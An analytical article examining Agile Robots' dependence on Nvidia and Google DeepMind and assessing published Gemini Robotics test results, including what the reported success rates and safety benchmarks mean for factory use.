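Agile Robots nevertheless depends more on Nvidia than on Google DeepMind, because Nvidia supplies much more than a model. Nvidia's processors train Agile Robots' own AI and run it on the Agile ONE, and Nvidia became a shareholder in November. 杨 (2026) reports in *英伟达升级 Isaac 机器人平台，联合思灵推出人形参考平台 Agile ONE SN* that Franka Robotics also uses Nvidia's Isaac tools, to control arms with spoken or written instructions. A Gemini model running on the Agile ONE itself would probably use Nvidia's computer too.

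Much of the industry is in the same position. Nvidia lists Agile Robots, Boston Dynamics, Figure, Neura and several others as companies that develop humanoids with its simulation tools. *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design* (Rojas, 2026) describes the October update as an attempt to draw more industrial robot makers into a single software system. A price rise or a shortage at Nvidia would therefore hurt Agile Robots' competitors too, whereas losing access to Gemini might hurt only Agile Robots.

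The recordings could make it easier to change models. Engineers can't transfer a fine-tuned Gemini model's skills directly to GR00T, but they can fine-tune GR00T on the same demonstrations if they have the right to use them. The rights are simplest for recordings made by teleoperation, because a person controls the robot. When Gemini controls it, the recorded movements are partly the output of Google's model, and AI companies commonly forbid customers from training competing models on such output. If the agreement includes a clause like that, Agile Robots could not train its own model on the recordings it accumulates while Gemini controls its robots.

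## Tests of Gemini Robotics models on Franka arms and other robots

Google DeepMind published its first results for a Gemini Robotics model on Franka arms in March 2025, a year before its agreement with Agile Robots. Agile Robots already owned the arms' maker by then, so these tests are evidence about its own group's hardware. Each later generation of DeepMind's vision-language-action model has also controlled a two-armed Franka robot:

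| Version | Published | Model on the Franka robot | Other main robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics | March 2025 | a separate, fine-tuned copy | ALOHA 2, Apollo |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | September 2025 | one model for all three robots | ALOHA, Apollo |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | July 2026 | one model for both robots | Apollo 2 |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | November 2026 | unknown | Apollo 2 |

The Franka Duo, the robot in the two latest versions, is an Agile Robots product. *DuoBench* (2026), a benchmark for two-armed robots, describes it as two FR3 arms in an arrangement that Franka Robotics defined. The arms' main working areas overlap, so both hands can work on the same part. The robot used in the benchmark has two-fingered grippers, a stereo camera between the arms and a camera on each wrist.

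The Franka Duo is the only Agile Robots product in Gasgoo's November report on Gemini Robotics 2.5, *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), as it was in Parada's July post on Gemini Robotics 2.

### The first Franka test

DeepMind had trained the first model on ALOHA 2 robots, whose arms have six joints each. Franka arms have seven joints, and their proportions and cameras are different, so for *Gemini Robotics* the team fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from the two Franka arms.

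The test tasks resembled factory work. In one, the robot had to stretch a rubber belt around a set of pulleys, and in another it had to push an electrical plug into a socket. On average it succeeded in 63% of its attempts. That was a good result for an unfamiliar robot in early 2025, but a job with three such steps in a row would succeed only about one time in four:

0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.25

For comparison, the team trained a separate controller, called a diffusion policy, for each task. These policies take no instructions. They start from a random movement and refine it in steps until it resembles the human demonstrations. Under familiar conditions, the Gemini model did about as well as the diffusion policies or slightly better. It did clearly better when the team changed the look of the scene, moved the objects to new starting positions or replaced them with objects of a different shape.

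Factories try to prevent these changes. If every part arrives in the same tray under the same lighting, a small single-task controller might do as well as Gemini, and the factory wouldn't depend on Google. The large model is more useful where products change often or parts arrive loose in a bin.

A footnote in *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, published six months later, describes DeepMind's earlier Franka and Apollo models as specialists with "little generalization beyond variations of the trained tasks". They could handle a different belt but probably could not do a task they had not been trained on.

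### One model for three robots

In version 1.5, DeepMind divided the work between two models. The reasoning model breaks a request into steps and passes each one in plain language to the action model, which is the vision-language-action model. The reasoning model also uses camera images to detect when a step is complete.

In DeepMind's example, a person asks a robot to pack a suitcase for London. The reasoning model looks up the weather forecast and sends the action model an instruction to pack the rain jacket. The action model splits this instruction into steps of a few seconds each, such as picking the jacket out of the wardrobe. It can also generate a short note before moving, such as one to shift the gripper to the left. These notes noticeably improved its results on multi-step tasks, such as sorting clothes by colour.

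A useful side effect for factories is that engineers can read the instructions and notes after a failure. But the reasoning model first has to detect the failure, and DeepMind describes it as doing this visually, so it could mistake a plug stuck on the rim of its socket for a finished step.

The more important change for Agile Robots was in training. Version 1.5 learned from recordings of thousands of tasks on all three robots. To measure how much one robot gains from the others' recordings, the team compared three versions of the model. The first learned from one robot's data, the second from all three robots' data, and the third from the same combined data using a method called Motion Transfer, which aligns the recordings so the model can pick out what the robots' movements have in common.

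The benefit depended on how much data a robot already had:

- ALOHA had a large dataset, and simply adding recordings from the other robots seemed to help it less. Motion Transfer made them more useful.
- The Franka pair had a moderate amount of data. It gained from the other robots' recordings and gained again from Motion Transfer.
- Apollo had little data of its own and gained the most from the others' recordings. Motion Transfer added less, possibly because a humanoid differs so much from the other two robots.

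Like Apollo, a new Agile Robots machine would start with almost no recordings of its own. It could probably learn a lot from other robots' data at first, but the more its body differs from theirs, the sooner it would need data of its own.

On the pair of Franka arms, Gemini Robotics 1.5 beat DeepMind's earlier on-device model in all four kinds of test: changed surroundings, reworded instructions, new positions or objects, and new tasks. The team alternated the models on the same robot, which prevents a change in lighting or a worn gripper from favouring one of them. As DeepMind acknowledges, the comparison is still uneven because the older model had less training data.

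Most of the paper's main results are progress scores, which give credit for partly finished tasks. These scores are useful to researchers but can mislead a buyer. For example, a robot that always completes the first three of a task's four equal stages but never the last has an average progress score of 75% and a success rate of zero. DeepMind also published success rates for the tests of skill transfer between robots, which show that the robots finished some of the tasks.

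### Gemini Robotics 2

The results for version 2 vary far more by task than by robot. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists these figures from DeepMind's charts:

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, Inspire hands | pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo, Inspire hands | pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| Apollo, Inspire hands | pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
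| Apollo, SharpaWave hands | unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Apollo, SharpaWave hands | tie a trash bag | 44% |
| Apollo, SharpaWave hands | handle a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Apollo, SharpaWave hands | screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo, SharpaWave hands | use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered grippers | general pick and place | 74.2% |

The two light-bulb tasks are the most informative for assembly work. The robot unscrewed the bulb 92% of the time but screwed it in only 36% of the time, although the hand, the bulb and the twisting movement are much the same in both tasks. The socket keeps an installed bulb straight, but to put one in, the robot has to line up the thread, press lightly and notice if the bulb has gone in crooked. Much of this depends on touch, and Parada describes the model as converting vision and language into motor control, without mentioning force. Inserting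 a connector or starting a screw poses the same difficulty.

The number of attempts was probably small, since all five SharpaWave percentages are multiples of four, as they would be with 25 attempts per task. With 10 successes in 25 attempts, the true success rate could be from about 23% to 59%. The order of the four hardest tasks therefore means little, but the gap between the two light-bulb tasks is too large to be chance.

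At a 74.2% success rate, the Franka Duo would fail about 258 times in 1,000 picks. The figure is for general pick and place, presumably with varied objects and no special preparation for any of them. A company installing the robot would normally fine-tune the model for its own parts and should get a better result. According to gmagazine, the same trained model ran the Franka Duo and the Apollo 2 with both kinds of hand, so DeepMind no longer needs a separate copy for each robot, which it did need in 2025.

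Speed was still a weakness in July. Parada wrote that the robots "have more to advance in movement speed", and The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* called them slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks. Humanoid Guide's figures do not include the time per attempt, which matters because a robot with an excellent success rate may still be too slow to use on a production line if it needs two minutes to place a part.

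### Version 2.5 and the Mercedes-Benz trial

DeepMind tested version 2.5 on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. According to 凤凰网, success rates rose by 30% to 100% over an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

The increase in success rate is probably relative, so a 100% increase means the rate doubled. A rate can double only if it started at 50% or lower, so the largest gains must have come on tasks that the older model failed at least half the time. If the success rate for tying a trash bag rose from 44% to 88%, for example, the robot would still fail about one time in eight. DeepMind's summary gives only the improvement, so it is hard to tell which tasks are now reliable.

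The best reliability figure is the 96% success rate of Apptronik's Apollo 2 at sorting metal brackets into containers for Mercedes-Benz in car factories. The reasoning model tracked the overall job, while version 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. According to 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said performance improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and dropped only slightly on the real production line.

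That small drop is encouraging, because a change of lighting or a different bin can easily disrupt a learned controller. The few weeks of training suggest that a good part of the 96% came from preparing the model for this one job. The new version may also have contributed a lot, since a 30% relative improvement on the Franka Duo's 74.2% would also give about 96%. The published figures don't separate the two effects.

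#### What 96% means on a production line

If the success rate applies to each bracket, and each pick succeeds or fails independently of the others, then in a shift of 1,000 picks:

1,000 × (1 − 0.96) = 40 failures

That is one failure every 12 minutes, or 40 in an eight-hour shift. Chance alone would make the number vary between about 28 and 52 from shift to shift.

Forty failures may be tolerable. If a worker needs a minute to deal with each, they take up 40 minutes of a shift, and one worker could look after several robots. But this works only if the failures are harmless and somebody notices them. A worker can deal with a dropped bracket in a minute, but the wrong bracket in the container could hold up the line or end up in a car. The 96% figure doesn't show how many failures were of each kind.

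It is also unclear what counts as one attempt. If an attempt is a container of ten brackets that must all be right, a 96% success rate means about 99.6% per bracket, or four failures in 1,000 picks. If an attempt is a single bracket, it means 40 failures in 1,000 picks, and the robot would fill a container of ten without a mistake only about 66% of the time.

DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the duration of the task or the pace of the line, 凤凰网 noted. Neither 凤凰网 nor Gasgoo mentions how often a person had to step in. The number of attempts makes a large difference to how much the result can support:

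| Attempts behind the 96% | Plausible failures per 1,000 picks (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 25 | 7 to 195 |
| 100 | 16 to 98 |
| 1,000 | 30 to 54 |

Second attempts could reduce failures considerably. If the reasoning model detected every failed pick and the robot tried again with the same chance of success, it would fail twice on only 1.6 brackets in 1,000. But a bracket wedged into the corner of a bin is likely to be just as hard to pick up the second time, and the 96% success rate may already include repeated attempts.

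Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a survey of robot capabilities, distinguishes between tasks validated in a laboratory, limited pilot deployments, and production deployments, which must prove their economic value and meet safety and quality requirements. The Mercedes-Benz trial went beyond the laboratory because it took place on working production lines, but it is a proof of concept, and its published results don't cover cost.

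#### Who can check the results

Nearly all the figures for these models come from DeepMind or its partners, and limited access to the models makes independent tests difficult. DeepMind has opened its reasoning models to outside developers since 2025, including Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, an April 2026 version that can read the needle on a pressure gauge. It has limited its action models to partners, with version 1.5 going to selected partners (Google DeepMind, 2025), version 2 to early-access partners, and version 2.5 to robotics partners.

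The hardware for a fair test already exists. *DuoBench* offers eleven two-armed tasks in simulation, some of which can also be run on a real Franka Duo, and laboratories can buy the same mounts and camera holders from Franka Robotics. A university with this setup could compare version 2.5 with Nvidia's GR00T on identical tasks if DeepMind gave it access. As a partner that also makes the robot, Agile Robots should be able to run such a test too, but its result would not be independent.

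### People, obstacles and unsafe instructions

DeepMind has worked on two different safety problems: keeping the robot from hitting people and objects around it, and keeping it from carrying out harmful instructions.

The reasoning model in version 2 detects people near the robot and can trigger a stop if someone comes too close. Parada called it DeepMind's safest robotics model so far on tests of human proximity and of obeying safety constraints. She gave no detection rate in her post, but referred readers to a separate safety report. Gasgoo reported, also without a figure, that version 2.5 behaves more safely around obstacles and people because it reasons about the situation.

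Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this feature as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It may be far from one. If a model detected 99.9% of the people who approached, and someone approached 50 times per eight-hour shift, it would miss one person every 20 shifts on average, or every 160 hours. Engineers often require a robot's safety functions to fail dangerously less than once in a million hours.

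The model's speed also matters, because a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 m for every second it spends analysing the image. If the model runs in a data centre, a lost network connection would also disable the check unless the robot stops by default. Factories will still need a laser scanner with its own safety circuit, which has neither problem.

The model is more useful for dangers that a scanner can't recognise, because a scanner measures only distance and can't distinguish a bare wire from a piece of string. In one of DeepMind's examples, the model identifies the risk of an electric shock in a video and works out the last moment when someone could prevent it. Used this way, the model adds protection to the conventional safety system, which still works if the model misses something.

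The second problem, harmful instructions, is easier to measure. With version 2, DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises an impossible task and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. In its documentation for the model, Google DeepMind (2026) reports significant gains in following safety instructions and monitoring people's safety.

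Another benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, appeared alongside version 2.5 and contains hundreds of dangerous requests disguised as ordinary ones. According to 凤凰网, the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for the version 2 reasoning model. The result applies to Argon, not to the action model that moves the robot, so a factory would benefit only if Argon, or an equally resistant reasoning model, checked every instruction before the action model received it.

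In most factories, people are more likely to give a robot an honest instruction that turns out to be dangerous, such as asking it to hand over a part that has just come out of a hot machine, than to try to trick it into doing harm. Tests of whether the model predicts such dangers are therefore more relevant to Agile Robots' customers than tests of its resistance to tricks.

### From a Franka Duo to a single FR3

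The Franka Duo consists of two FR3 arms, so results on it apply almost directly to two FR3 arms in the same arrangement. An owner who moves the cameras or fits other grippers will probably have to fine-tune the model. Using a single FR3 is a bigger change because it can't hold a socket and push in the plug at the same time. It would need a clamp to hold one of the parts, and the model would have to learn to work with the clamp.

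A Franka Duo could probably learn to sort brackets as well as Apollo 2 did, provided the brackets were within the arms' reach and light enough for their 3 kg payload. Its grippers are simpler to control than five-fingered hands, and DeepMind already has Franka recordings from at least two generations of training. Nobody has published such a test, though, and a two-fingered gripper may handle brackets tangled in a bin less well than a five-fingered hand would.

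The belt and plug tasks from 2025 are closer to the assembly work that Agile Robots' customers want. The only Franka success rate for these tasks is the old average of 63%. The newer models are much better in general, so they would almost certainly score higher, but the light-bulb result suggests that assembly may not have improved as much as picking.

### Thor arms

The Thor arms' six joints should not be a serious obstacle. ALOHA 2's arms also have six, and DeepMind's on-device version 2 has adapted to robots with different numbers of joints. Parada gave the Dexmate, SO101 and Trossen robots as examples. The SO101 is a small, inexpensive arm that hobbyists can build, and its mistakes do little damage. A Thor 12 could do more damage because it can carry 12 kg at up to 3.7 m/s.

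Stiffness is the larger problem. Suppose the model misjudges the depth of a bin and sends the gripper to a point 5 mm below its floor. An FR3 with a stiffness of 500 N/m would press on the floor with:

500 N/m × 0.005 m = 2.5 N

A Thor under ordinary position control would keep pushing until the bin moved, the gripper bent or the arm's collision detection stopped it. Learned controllers frequently make such small errors, and a compliant arm absorbs many of them. The same model could therefore have a lower success rate on a Thor even if it chose equally good target positions.

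The Franka results are weak evidence about how well any Thor arm would plug in connectors, except perhaps the Thor 7 Pro, which has torque sensors in its joints. A springy gripper or a force sensor at the wrist would help the other Thor arms with this task. Sorting loose parts is a sensible first job for them because it needs little force control once the gripper is holding the part.

### Agile ONE

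Of the robots DeepMind has tested, Apptronik's Apollo 2 is the closest match for the Agile ONE, but DeepMind began working with Apptronik's robots much earlier. It fine-tuned its first Gemini Robotics model for an Apollo in 2025 and included Apollo recordings in the training data for version 1.5. No published evidence indicates that any version was trained on data from an Agile ONE.

Moving the model to a new humanoid is possible in principle. *CLIFT* fine-tuned DeepMind's on-device model for the Unitree G1, a humanoid from another manufacturer, and left balance to a separate controller trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Agile Robots could connect Gemini to the Agile ONE in the same way, with its own software keeping the robot upright. Version 2 can also control a whole humanoid, including its legs, but giving Google's model a larger role in balance would make the safety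 assessment harder.

The Mercedes-Benz result provides little evidence of how well the model controls legs, since the published descriptions mention only that version 2.5 controlled the robot's arms and hands. If Apollo 2 stood in one place while it sorted the brackets, the result is as relevant to an Agile ONE on wheels as to one that walks. The figures for harder whole-body tasks come from the July tests, in which Apollo picked things up from the floor less than half the time.

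The hands also differ. DeepMind's most delicate humanoid demonstrations in July used the SharpaWave hand, which has 22 degrees of freedom, while the Agile Hand has 16. Finger positions that work on one would not fit the other, so Agile Robots would have to record new demonstrations for its hand. The Agile Hand's joint torque sensors could help with the tasks version 2 did worst on, if the model learned to use their readings.

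The most realistic near-term uses for Gemini on an Agile ONE are therefore picking up boxes or sorting simple parts, after some weeks of training on the robot itself. The fine manipulation that Agile Robots also advertises is more like screwing in a light bulb, which Apollo managed about a third of the time.
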